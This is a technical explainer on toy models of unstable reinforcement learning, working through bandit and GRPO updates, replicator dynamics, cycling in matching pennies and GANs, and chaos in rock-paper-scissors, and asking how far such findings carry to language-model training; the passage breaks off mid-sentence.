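# Small toy models of unstable reinforcement learning, and how far their findings carry to language models

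## What a toy model of reinforcement learning is, and why anyone uses one

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and reward. The program (the learner) chooses an action, receives a number that scores the result, and changes so that high-scoring actions become more likely. AI companies use this method on language models already trained on a large body of text. The model writes several answers to a question, a verifier marks each one right or wrong, and an algorithm makes the right ones more likely. The verifier can be a program, such as a set of software tests, or another model.

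A toy model is a learning problem with so few variables that a researcher can calculate its behaviour or draw it in full. Typical examples have only two or three possible actions and a table of rewards. Researchers build them to study training that fails to settle. Learning can circle around a solution without approaching it, wander chaotically, or collapse. "Collapse" can mean that nearly all probability concentrates on one or a few answers, or that reward falls suddenly and stays low, and either can happen without the other.

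### Large runs that fail

Much of the interest in such small problems comes from trouble with large ones. In *R3L*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained language models on ALFWorld, a text-only simulation of household tasks. Under GRPO (group relative policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm), the reward began to climb around step 100 and then stalled near 0.4. Around step 190, the gradient norm, which measures the size of the signal behind each update, spiked above 400. After step 200, the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from a reference model's, passed 10.

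*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a slower build-up to collapse in models that learn to use a search engine. Between steps 60 and 120, the reward kept rising while the probability of correct answers fell, so the run would have looked healthy from the reward alone. After about step 120, that probability dropped sharply and the gradients exploded. Larger models fail too. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a coding agent built on the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B whose training reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050 within 29 logged steps.

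It is easier to see that a training run has collapsed than to find out why. GRPO generates answers with a copy of the model and refreshes that copy at intervals. When Shi and colleagues varied the interval on ALFWorld, GRPO scored 0.720 with a refresh at every step, 0.716 at every fifth and 0.742 at every twentieth, but the run with a refresh at every tenth step collapsed after a peak of 0.389. If stale copies alone caused the collapse, the run with the stalest copies should have done worst. (The 0.720 also seems inconsistent with the plateau near 0.4 in their training curves.) *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a run on Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, in which accuracy fell to zero as the gradient spiked. A rerun with the same random seeds did not collapse.

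Repeating runs would help, but it takes too much compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Individual comparison runs used up to 16,000 GPU-hours, and the largest run used 100,000. Some design choices became unstable only after 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, so shorter trials would have missed those failures.

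A two-action learning problem runs in a fraction of a second on a laptop. A researcher can repeat it ten thousand times, change one setting while holding the rest fixed, and often solve the equations instead of running a simulation. But the small problem omits almost everything about a language model, so its results are only hypotheses about how a language model will train, and they are sometimes misleading.

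### Policies, advantages and GRPO

A policy is the set of probabilities with which a learner chooses its actions; for a language model, the actions are its answers. A softmax policy keeps one adjustable number per action, the logit $y(a)$, and obtains the probabilities by exponentiating the logits and normalising:

$$\pi(a)=\frac{e^{y(a)}}{\sum_b e^{y(b)}}$$

Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing.

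A policy gradient update moves the policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. Most versions use the advantage, which is an action's reward minus a baseline, usually the current average reward. Actions with positive advantage become more likely. Subtracting the baseline reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains.

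GRPO takes its baseline from a group of answers to the same prompt. An answer with reward $R_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose that one answer in eight is right (reward 1) and the rest are wrong (reward 0). The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.331, so the right answer gets +2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. With four right answers out of eight, the advantages are +1 and −1. GRPO also clips the update, so that no single batch can push a probability too far, and it often includes a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy away from a reference policy.

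Dividing by the standard deviation is risky when rewards nearly tie. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studied agents that received a small reward for prediction in addition to the reward for success. In groups where every attempt failed, only the small reward differed between attempts. The division inflated the advantages to between 5 and 9 in size, compared with about 0.1 without it. Success fell to zero at all three group sizes: at step 85 with groups of four, step 135 with groups of eight and step 80 with groups of sixteen.

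### A whole answer as one action

The smallest toy models are bandits. In a bandit the learner makes one choice, receives one reward and starts again, and nothing about its situation changes in between. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues that a language model's whole answer can be treated as one such choice, even though the model writes it one token (word fragment) at a time. When the model adds a token, the new context is the old text plus that token, so nothing random happens outside the model. The reward arrives only at the end and scores the whole text. The problem therefore reduces to a prompt, one choice among all possible answers, and a reward. The probability of choosing an answer is the product of its token probabilities.

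The argument is weaker when a model uses tools, because search results enter the context from outside. A bandit with a separate logit for each action also lacks the parameters that many answers share in every real network. Deng and colleagues attribute the decline in their runs partly to such overlap, because many wrong attempts open with the same correct search as the right ones, and penalising the wrong attempts lowers the probability of the right ones too. A two-action bandit cannot reproduce this effect, since its average update always raises the probability of the better action.

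A matrix game extends the bandit to more than one learner. Each player picks one action, and a table gives the payoffs. A set of policies, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only its own policy. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One player wins a point if the coins match, and the other wins a point if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both players to show heads half the time, and the policies of simple learners tend to circle it.

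### One update, worked through

Take a bandit with two actions whose average rewards are $r_1$ and $r_2$, and let $p$ be the probability of the first. The expected reward is $J=pr_1+(1-p)r_2$. Under a softmax policy, $p$ rises with the first logit at the rate $p(1-p)$ and falls with the second at the same rate, so

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial y_1}=p(1-p)(r_1-r_2),\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial y_2}=-p(1-p)(r_1-r_2)$$

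The first action's advantage is $r_1-J=(1-p)(r_1-r_2)$. Its logit therefore moves by its probability times its advantage. The same holds for any number of actions, and Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, write the general update as

$$\Delta y(a)=\eta\,\pi(a)\,[u(a)-\bar u]$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $u(a)$ the action's payoff and $\bar u$ the average payoff.

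With $r_1=1$, $r_2=0$, $\eta=1$ and $p=0.1$, the product $p(1-p)$ is 0.09, so the first logit rises by 0.09 and the second falls by the same amount. The gap between them widens by 0.18, which takes $p$ from 0.1 to 0.117. The same rule takes $p$ from 0.5 to 0.622 in one step, but from 0.01 to only 0.0102, so learning is quick when the learner is undecided and very slow when the better action is rare.

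### The replicator equation and an extra factor

Evolutionary game theory has a similar rule for how the share of a strategy in a population changes. The replicator equation makes an action's probability grow in proportion to its payoff above the average:

$$\dot\pi(a)=\pi(a)\,[u(a)-\bar u]$$

The dot stands for the rate of change over time. The right-hand side matches the logit update above, which makes the two rules easy to confuse. Here, though, it is the speed of the probability itself, whereas in the softmax policy gradient it is the speed of the logit. Converting logits to probabilities brings in another factor of $\pi(a)$. With $A(a)$ for the advantage, Hennes and colleagues give the result as

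$$\dot\pi(a)=\pi(a)\Big(\pi(a)A(a)-\sum_b \pi(b)^2A(b)\Big)$$

For two actions, the replicator equation becomes $\dot p=p(1-p)(r_1-r_2)$, and the softmax policy gradient becomes $\dot p=2p^2(1-p)^2(r_1-r_2)$. With a reward difference of 1, $p$ rises from 0.01 to 0.5 in about 4.6 units of time under the replicator equation and about 54 under the softmax gradient. Starting from 0.001, the times are 6.9 and 506.

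Hennes and colleagues showed how this hurts a learner when circumstances change. Their learner played matching pennies against a scripted opponent that showed heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails afterwards. The learner also had a third action that always lost. Its regret, the reward it missed by not playing the best single action throughout, grew in proportion to the number of rounds, while the regret of Hedge, an algorithm that follows the replicator equation in continuous time, stayed constant. Some policy gradients do follow the replicator equation on average. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) derives the equation for bandits from the natural policy gradient, which measures the length of a step by the change in probabilities rather than logits.

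The extra factor also breaks ties. Under the replicator equation, the probabilities of two actions with equal rewards stay in the same ratio. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) proved that under softmax gradient ascent, if two options share the top reward, the one that starts ahead keeps growing relative to the other. They also proved that the probability of every option below the top reward goes to zero, and they tested this second result on Gemma 3 1B, a one-billion-parameter model. They first trained it to respond about half the time as "Alice", who answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and otherwise as "Bob", who does the reverse. Then they rewarded only correct answers to A questions. Alice's share went to 1. Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on A and fell from 0.40 to zero on B, although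 the questions under the two labels were identical.

This is how a toy model is supposed to be used, but the team built the network to resemble the equations. The test therefore shows that the prediction holds in a real network when the assumptions are roughly true. It gives much less reason to think that ordinary language models divide into such clearly separate parts.

### How to read a small dynamical system

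An update rule for a few variables defines a dynamical system, which is a set of possible states and a rule for how the state changes over time. The rule is called a flow if time is continuous and a map if time moves in steps. A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged. The two-action bandit has fixed points at $p=0$ and $p=1$.

A fixed point is stable if small nudges away from it die out. Close to the point, a smooth rule is almost linear, so the eigenvalues of its matrix of partial derivatives give the growth rates of a nudge. In a flow, small nudges die out if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, and some of them grow if any real part is positive. An imaginary part adds rotation. When two variables have purely imaginary eigenvalues, the linear approximation predicts closed loops, and the terms it leaves out determine whether the true path spirals inwards, spirals outwards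 or keeps circling. In a map, small nudges die out if every eigenvalue has an absolute value below 1.

For a single variable, the eigenvalue is a slope. With a reward difference of 1, the replicator equation has slope +1 at $p=0$ and −1 at $p=1$, so $p$ leaves 0 and settles at 1 exponentially fast. The softmax gradient has slope zero at both ends, so the linear test can't determine stability there, and the probability of the worse action shrinks only like $1/(2t)$. Walton (2020), in *A Short Note on Soft-max and Policy Gradients in Bandits Problems*, also treats the softmax rule as a differential equation and derives a bound on its regret.

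Some language-model failures resemble fixed points. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a GRPO run in which all four sampled answers to a prompt became nearly identical. The answers received equal rewards, so their advantages were zero and the model stopped learning the task. The paper calls this state a "degenerate fixed point", although the term is a little loose because the KL penalty was still pulling the policy back towards the reference.

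The logistic map, $x_{t+1}=rx_t(1-x_t)$, illustrates the remaining terms with one variable. At $r=2.5$ the state settles at a fixed point, 0.6. The eigenvalue there is −0.5, so each step halves a small nudge and flips its sign. The eigenvalue at the fixed point falls as $r$ grows, reaching −1 at $r=3$. Beyond that value the fixed point still exists but repels nearby states. At $r=3.2$ the state settles into a cycle, alternating between about 0.51 and 0.80. The change at $r=3$ is a bifurcation, a change in which outcomes exist or are stable as a setting passes a threshold. In training, the setting is often the learning rate. *Understanding Individual Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi, 2025) uses a pair of logistic maps as its example of coupled systems.

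At $r=4$ the map is chaotic. The state stays between 0 and 1 and there is no random input, yet tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. The Lyapunov exponent is their average growth rate, and a positive value in a bounded system is the usual sign of chaos. Here it is $\ln 2$ per step, so a small error doubles each step on average, and an initial error of one part in a million makes a forecast useless after about twenty steps.

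### What the average motion leaves out

The differential equations above are mean-field equations, which describe how learning proceeds on average. Real learners take finite steps and sample their actions, and both matter even in the two-action bandit.

After drawing action $A$ and receiving reward $R$, a learner typically changes each logit by $(R-b)(\mathbb{1}[A=a]-\pi(a))$ times the learning rate, the form that *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) calls the regular estimator. Here $\mathbb{1}[A=a]$ is 1 for the action drawn and 0 for the others, and $b$ is the average reward. With $p=0.1$ again and a learning rate of 1, the learner has a one-in-ten chance of drawing the better action, which raises that action's logit by 0.81 and $p$ to 0.36. Otherwise it draws the worse action, which raises the better action's logit by 0.01 and $p$ to 0.102. The average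 change in the better action's logit is 0.09, as calculated earlier, but no single step has that size. The average of the two new values of $p$, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.128, rather than the 0.117 that a step of the average size would give, because the softmax is curved and the steps are large enough for the curvature to matter.

The gap becomes large over ten steps. Ten average updates raise $p$ from 0.1 to 0.79, but about 31% of individual learners draw the worse action all ten times, and their $p$ reaches only 0.12.

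Smaller steps bring learning closer to the mean-field equation, which is the limit as the step size goes to zero. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* describes bandit learning as a drift plus random diffusion. The replicator part of the drift is proportional to the learning rate, while the diffusion and a further correction to the drift are proportional to its square. Halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps needed to drift the same distance, but each step adds a quarter of the variance, so the total variance halves.

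Rudd-Jones and colleagues note that replicator models also omit exploration rules and neural-network approximation. They argue that these models explain well why players of rock-paper-scissors cycle, but are much worse at describing what an individual learner will do.

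## Matching pennies: why two learners circle each other

In matching pennies, call the player who wins when the coins agree the matcher, and the other the mismatcher. Each cell of the table gives the matcher's payoff first:

| | Mismatcher: heads | Mismatcher: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Matcher: heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Matcher: tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

Let $p$ be the probability that the matcher shows heads and $q$ the probability that the mismatcher does. The matcher's expected payoff is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$, and the mismatcher's is the negative of that. The equilibrium is at $p=q=\tfrac12$.

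It helps to measure each policy from the equilibrium. With $x=q-\tfrac12$ and $y=p-\tfrac12$, the matcher's payoff is $4xy$. The 4 only changes the speed of learning, so the game becomes

$$\min_x\max_y\;xy$$

This is exact if the players adjust their probabilities directly and neither probability has reached 0 or 1. For softmax players it holds near the equilibrium, where a probability moves in proportion to the gap between the two logits. Many other games contain a product like this near their equilibrium, but unlike matching pennies, they usually also have terms in $x^2$ or $y^2$ that can damp the motion.

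### Circles in continuous time

If both players follow their gradients continuously, the mismatcher moves down the slope of $xy$ and the matcher moves up it:

$$\dot x=-y,\qquad \dot y=x$$

The squared distance from equilibrium, $x^2+y^2$, changes at the rate $2x(-y)+2y(x)=0$, so the path is a circle. The matrix of partial derivatives, $\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$, has eigenvalues $+i$ and $-i$. Their real parts are zero, which also shows that play moves neither towards equilibrium nor away from it. The equations are exactly linear, so there are no neglected terms that could change this. One turn around the circle takes $2\pi$ units of time.

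Suppose the matcher favours heads. The mismatcher gains by showing tails more often, so $x$ falls. Once the mismatcher favours tails, the matcher does better with tails too, and $y$ starts to fall. When $y$ reaches zero, the matcher is playing the equilibrium policy, but the mismatcher is then farthest from equilibrium, so the matcher's gradient is at its largest and pushes $y$ below zero. A quarter of a cycle later, the mismatcher overshoots equilibrium in the same way.

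### Three ways to take a step

A computer has to take finite steps, and it turns out to matter a great deal how it takes them. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, worked through this same game. The obvious method is for both players to move at once, with step size $h$:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-hy_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+hx_t$$

Squaring and adding the two lines cancels the cross terms and leaves

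$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+h^2)(x_t^2+y_t^2)$$

The distance from equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+h^2}$ at every step. With $h=0.1$, it grows by about half a per cent per step and is about 1.64 times as large after 100 steps. Smaller steps slow the growth. With $h=0.01$, the same stretch of time takes 1,000 steps, and the distance grows by only about 5%. But no schedule of shrinking steps can bring play closer to equilibrium, because every factor is greater than 1. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, explain this geometrically. The continuous path is a circle, and each gradient step follows a tangent, which leads out of the circle.

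In alternating updates, the players take turns. The mismatcher moves first, and the matcher responds to the new $x$:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-hy_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+hx_{t+1}$$

This small change stops the outward spiral, though play still doesn't converge to the equilibrium. The updates now preserve $x^2+y^2-hxy$ exactly, which for $h$ below 2 confines play to an ellipse. With $h=0.1$ the ellipse is almost a circle, about 5% longer than it is wide. Bailey and colleagues proved a similar result for payoff matrices of any size. They also showed that a player who takes turns and uses a fixed step has bounded regret, however the opponent updates.

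The extragradient method does reach the equilibrium. Both players take a trial step and compute the gradients at the trial point, then go back and apply those gradients from where they started:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-h(y_t+hx_t),\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+h(x_t-hy_t)$$

In effect, each player responds to where the other is about to be. Multiplying out the update gives two new terms, $-h^2x_t$ and $-h^2y_t$, which point toward the equilibrium. With these terms, each step multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by $1-h^2+h^4$. With $h=0.1$, the distance falls to about 0.61 of its starting value after 100 steps. The players converge for any $h$ below 1, and they converge fastest when $h$ is about 0.71, where each step removes 13% of the distance.

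Extragradient needs two gradient calculations per update. Optimistic methods need only one new calculation because they reuse an old gradient. Each player moves by twice the current gradient minus the previous one. In this game with $h=0.1$, that shrinks the distance to equilibrium to roughly 0.60 in 100 steps, as well as extragradient does with half as many gradient calculations. Gidel and colleagues proposed an equivalent rule called extrapolation from the past.

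### Replicator learning and multiplicative weights

The calculation so far treats $x$ and $y$ as free to take any value. Learners that follow the replicator equation keep their probabilities between 0 and 1, and in matching pennies they move as follows:

$$\dot p=2p(1-p)(2q-1),\qquad \dot q=-2q(1-q)(2p-1)$$

The product $p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$ stays constant along these paths. It is largest at the equilibrium and falls to zero at the edges, so each starting point lies on a closed loop. The softmax policy gradient has an extra factor of $\pi(a)$ and preserves a different quantity, $\frac{1}{p(1-p)}+\frac{1}{q(1-q)}$. It also circles the equilibrium, but more slowly and along loops of a different shape.

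For larger games, the conserved quantity is the total KL divergence of the players' policies from an equilibrium $\pi^*$ in which every action has positive probability:

$$\sum_i\sum_a \pi_i^*(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi_i^*(a)}{\pi_i(a)}$$

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) uses a general form of this quantity to prove that learning is recurrent in every two-player zero-sum game with such an equilibrium. This means that from almost every starting point, play returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. Play need not repeat exactly, since with more than two actions it can wander for a long time before coming back.

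The proof tracks how much more payoff each action has accumulated than a fixed reference action. The payoff of each of a player's actions depends only on the opponent's policy, so the motion of these differences preserves volume. A small cloud of starting points can change shape but can't shrink to a point. The conserved quantity also keeps every path within bounds. Almost every path must therefore return close to its starting point, by a theorem Poincaré proved in 1890.

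The result covers a family of learning rules that differ in the regulariser that turns accumulated payoff into probabilities. A different kind of regularisation, a lasting pull towards a fixed policy, can damp the cycle. The result also requires an equilibrium that uses every action. Mertikopoulos and colleagues showed that when some actions are used in no equilibrium, play first drops them and then cycles among the rest. If the only equilibrium is a single action for each player, play converges to it.

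Multiplicative weights is the discrete counterpart of the replicator equation. It multiplies each action's probability by $e^{hu(a)}$, where $h$ is the step size and $u(a)$ is the action's payoff, and then normalises. The replicator equation cycles, but Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that multiplicative weights moves away from any equilibrium that uses every action and drifts to the boundary, where some probabilities are zero. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, reached the same conclusion for every constant step size.

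The tangent picture also explains this drift. In terms of logits, each update is a straight step along the tangent to a curve of constant total divergence. Because the divergence is a convex function of the logits, such a step can't lower it. This holds for any step size, so taking smaller steps doesn't stop the drift. Bailey and Piliouras found the same drift when step sizes decrease over time and when the two players use different regularisers.

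Near the boundary, a player shows the same side almost every time for a long stretch, then quickly switches to the other side for another long stretch. Anyone who looked at the policy during one of these stretches would see nearly all its probability on one action and might think it had collapsed permanently.

Multiplicative weights still drifts away from the equilibria when the players sample their actions, according to *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021). Discrete learning rules can also behave differently from the equation they approximate in games that aren't zero-sum. *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) compares three discrete rules that all approach the replicator equation as the step size shrinks. In simple two-action congestion games, where the equation always converges, one of the rules converges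 at every step size, while multiplicative weights almost always becomes chaotic if the step is large enough.

### The average can converge when the policy does not

Textbooks often say that such methods converge to equilibrium in zero-sum games. They mean the average of all the policies played so far, and the reason is easy to see in the small game. Under both simultaneous and alternating updates, $x$ changes by $-hy_t$ at each step. Adding up $T$ steps and dividing gives

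$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}y_t=\frac{x_0-x_T}{hT}$$

The left side is the average of $y$. Alternating updates keep $x$ bounded, so the average shrinks towards zero like $1/T$ even though $y$ keeps oscillating. Under simultaneous updates, $x_T$ grows exponentially, faster than the $T$ in the denominator, so the average diverges too.

Real probabilities can't grow without limit, so in many cases the players' average policies still approach equilibrium even though play itself moves away from it. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) proves that under gradient descent with a fixed step, in games with two actions per player, play moves away from equilibrium but regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Low regret keeps the average policies close to equilibrium because, if neither player could have earned more than $\varepsilon$ extra per round by sticking to one action,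 neither can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by departing from the pair of average policies.

For the replicator equation with two actions, the regret bound of Mertikopoulos and colleagues limits average regret to $\ln 2/t$ after time $t$. After 100 units of time, this limit is below 0.007, but the loop is as wide as it was at the start. Low average regret therefore does not show whether the policy has settled.

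In practice, the user ends up with the policy from the end of training, called the *last iterate*, which may not converge even when the average policy does. Suppose the matcher's probability of heads swings between 0.1 and 0.9 with an average of 0.5. No opponent can exploit the average policy, but if training stops when the probability is 0.9, an opponent who always shows tails wins 0.8 points per round.

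In a matrix game, one can store the running average of the probabilities. This is harder with neural networks, because an exact average of the behaviour would require keeping every past network and drawing one at random for each game. Averaging the parameters takes little compute, and Gidel and colleagues tried it, but a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so the averaged network need not behave like the average of the networks. Most training runs produce the last network, or something close to it.

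The curvature of networks can also create new stopping points. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Flokas and Piliouras, 2019) studies players who control the inputs of smooth functions whose outputs enter a zero-sum game like this one. The cycles remain, but learning can also stop at points that are not solutions of the game.

### The Dirac-GAN

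The best-known attempt to apply this diagnosis to large networks came from image generation, before language models became the main subject. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator scores images as real or generated. The game has the same structure, but it isn't reinforcement learning. The generator receives a gradient through the discriminator, so it doesn't need to sample rewards. GAN training was notorious for failing, often through mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of image.

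Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced the problem to two numbers. In their Dirac-GAN, all the real data sit at zero. The generator always outputs a single number $\theta$, and the discriminator gives a number $z$ the score $\psi z$. The generator minimises and the discriminator maximises

$$L(\theta,\psi)=f(\psi\theta)+f(0),\qquad f(t)=-\ln(1+e^{-t})$$

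Near the equilibrium at $\theta=\psi=0$, the first term is a constant plus $\tfrac12\psi\theta$, which is the product from matching pennies. The eigenvalues are $\pm\tfrac12 i$. In continuous time, $\theta^2+\psi^2$ stays constant even far from equilibrium. Simultaneous steps spiral outwards at every learning rate, while alternating steps followed stable cycles in simulations. When the generator reaches the real data, the discriminator's slope is at its steepest and pushes the generator past the data.

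They then added a penalty of $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$ on the discriminator's slope. The eigenvalues become

$$-\frac{\gamma}{2}\pm\sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4}-\frac14}$$

For any positive $\gamma$, the real part is negative and the path converges to the equilibrium. With $\gamma=0.1$, simultaneous steps that start near the equilibrium converge for learning rates below 0.4, and at $\gamma=1$ the rotation disappears. In real networks, the penalty applies to the slope of the discriminator's score with respect to its input image. R1 penalizes that slope at real images, and R2 at generated ones. Mescheder and colleagues proved that training with either version converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium and the generator can reproduce the data exactly.

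The R1 penalty also worked on large image models, where training without it quickly ended in mode collapse. It kept training stable on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on faces at a resolution of 1024 by 1024.

That is good evidence that the fix works, but weaker evidence that the toy model explains the original failure. The large runs failed through mode collapse, which can't happen in a generator with one output, and Mescheder and colleagues noted that they had no reliable way to detect non-convergence in high dimensions. The toy model was also misleading in at least one case. WGAN-GP, a popular method that pushes the discriminator's slope towards one instead of zero, fails to converge on the Dirac-GAN, but they acknowledged that other groups had used it successfully.

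In the toy game, extrapolation makes the learners converge instead of diverging. The gains were smaller when Gidel and colleagues applied averaging and extrapolation to a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Two measures of image quality improved by 4 to 6% over an earlier method.

### Was cycling the main trouble?

In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) tested whether real GANs also rotate during training. They trained two kinds of GAN on artificial data, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and measured the direction of the combined gradient along the straight line between early and late parameters. They found substantial rotation around the points where training ended up. Those points were stable, so the parameters spiralled inward instead of circling endlessly as in the toy game. The points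 were not Nash equilibria, because the generator could still have reduced its loss with the discriminator frozen. The generators performed very well anyway, so failure to reach a Nash equilibrium seems a poor explanation of bad results.

In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks by Solving Ordinary Differential Equations*, Qin, Wu and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) argued that pure rotation doesn't apply to GANs built from neural networks. Part of the discriminator's loss comes from real images and doesn't depend on the generator, and this part can supply damping. In the Dirac-GAN, a linear discriminator gives data at zero the same score whatever its slope, so this part is the constant $f(0)$ and supplies no damping.

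On this view, the finite steps cause the problem. In the team's two-variable example, which has a little damping, the continuous path ends at about 0.14 of its starting distance from the centre after 40 units of time. Over the same period, ordinary gradient steps of size 0.2 increase the distance about sevenfold, while Heun's method, which is more accurate, converges. The team trained competitive image models with such methods, though they also needed a penalty to keep the generator's gradients from exploding. More accurate steps don't help if the true path is a circle, because they only follow the circle more closely. Extragradient reaches the centre of the undamped game because its error happens to point inwards.

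The disagreement is about how much damping real data provide. Mescheder and colleagues had argued that natural images occupy a thin surface in the space of all possible images, and that nothing in the real data flattens the discriminator's slope at right angles to that surface. If the real data in the Dirac-GAN have a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of zero, the eigenvalues gain a negative real part of only −0.00125, so the path needs about 64 turns to shrink by a factor of $e$. Simultaneous steps converge only if the learning rate is below 0.01. Both teams can therefore be right, because the continuous path converges in principle while ordinary training still spirals outwards.

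A later result suggests that analysis near equilibrium misses much of what goes wrong. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the eigenvalue analysis for a newer loss that scores each generated image relative to a real one, and again proved that R1 alone is enough for convergence near the equilibrium. But when Huang and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial set with 1,000 equally common kinds of image, training with R1 alone diverged early under both losses. Varying the penalty's strength from 0.1 to 100 did not help the new loss. Huang and colleagues point out that networks are very unlikely to be near an equilibrium early in training. In the runs that diverged, the discriminator's gradients exploded on generated images, where R1 has little effect.

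Adding R2 made training stable under both losses. The generator trained with the new loss produced all 1,000 kinds of image, but the one trained with the old loss still produced only 693. The missing kinds were therefore a separate fault from the instability.

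## Rock-paper-scissors and a two-road game: two ways learning becomes chaotic

The circling in matching pennies is easy to forecast. A small error in the starting policies puts the learners on a neighbouring loop with a slightly different period, so the forecast error grows slowly and at a steady rate. Under chaos it grows exponentially. The replicator equation can't produce chaos in matching pennies, because the two probabilities trace a path on a flat square. That path can't cross itself, so it can only settle, loop or head for the edge. A third action gives the path more dimensions to move in, which makes chaos possible.

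### Rock-paper-scissors with unequal ties

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied rock-paper-scissors with one extra number for each player, the payoff for a tie. The first player's payoffs are:

| First player's action | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | $\epsilon_x$ | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | $\epsilon_x$ | −1 |
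| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | $\epsilon_x$ |

The second player has the same table with $\epsilon_y$ in place of $\epsilon_x$, and both numbers lie between −1 and 1. The paper's example is two broadcasters competing for one time slot. The audience prefers sport to news, news to drama and drama to sport. If both companies show the same thing, the audience may like one company's version better.

Write $x$ and $y$ for the two policies and $A$ and $B$ for the two payoff tables. If both players learn by the replicator equation, then

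$$\dot x_i=x_i\big[(Ay)_i-x\cdot Ay\big],\qquad \dot y_j=y_j\big[(Bx)_j-y\cdot Bx\big]$$

where $(Ay)_i$ is the payoff of action $i$ against the opponent's current policy and $x\cdot Ay$ is the player's average payoff. There are six probabilities, but each player's three must add up to one, which leaves four independent variables.

To find what the motion conserves, divide each equation by its own probability and add up all six. Wins and losses cancel, and only the ties remain:

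$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln(x_1x_2x_3\,y_1y_2y_3)=(\epsilon_x+\epsilon_y)\,(1-3\,x\cdot y)$$

If one player's gain from a tie is the other's loss, then $\epsilon_y=-\epsilon_x$ and the game is zero-sum. The right-hand side is then zero, so the product of the six probabilities never changes. This product is the conserved KL divergence of the previous section in another form, since all three actions have probability one third at equilibrium.

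One conserved quantity confines a path in four dimensions to a three-dimensional surface, and three dimensions are enough for chaos. When ties are neutral ($\epsilon_x=\epsilon_y=0$), the motion is restricted further, and each path in the simulations by Sato and colleagues stayed on a torus, a two-dimensional surface shaped like the skin of a doughnut. The path winds around the torus in two directions at once, with a steady rhythm in each, so it is predictable even though it may never repeat exactly.

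When the first player gains $\epsilon$ from each tie and the second player loses it, the equilibrium stays where it was and the product of probabilities is still constant. The eigenvalues at the equilibrium are still purely imaginary, $\pm i\sqrt{3+\epsilon^2}/3$, so a small circuit takes about 10.9 units of time with neutral ties and 10.5 at $\epsilon=0.5$. This linear analysis shows no sign of chaos, but farther from the equilibrium some of the tori break up, and paths that started on them wander through a larger region.

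### How the chaos showed up

A path in four dimensions is hard to draw, so Sato and colleagues plotted $x_1$ against $y_2$ only at the points where the path crossed the slice $x_2-x_1+y_2-y_1=0$. This kind of plot is called a Poincaré section. A path on a torus leaves points along a closed curve, while a chaotic path scatters them over an area. They used 25 starting points, $x=(0.5,\ 0.01k,\ 0.5-0.01k)$ and $y=(0.5,\ 0.25,\ 0.25)$ for $k$ from 1 to 25. With neutral ties, the sections showed only curves. At $\epsilon=0.25$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, they also showed scattered regions, finely interwoven with the remaining curves.

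Scattered dots can also come from a careless simulation. Ordinary finite steps drift outwards in zero-sum games, so Sato and colleagues used a method of integration that respects the conserved structure. They also computed the Lyapunov exponents. The largest ones, per unit of time, were:

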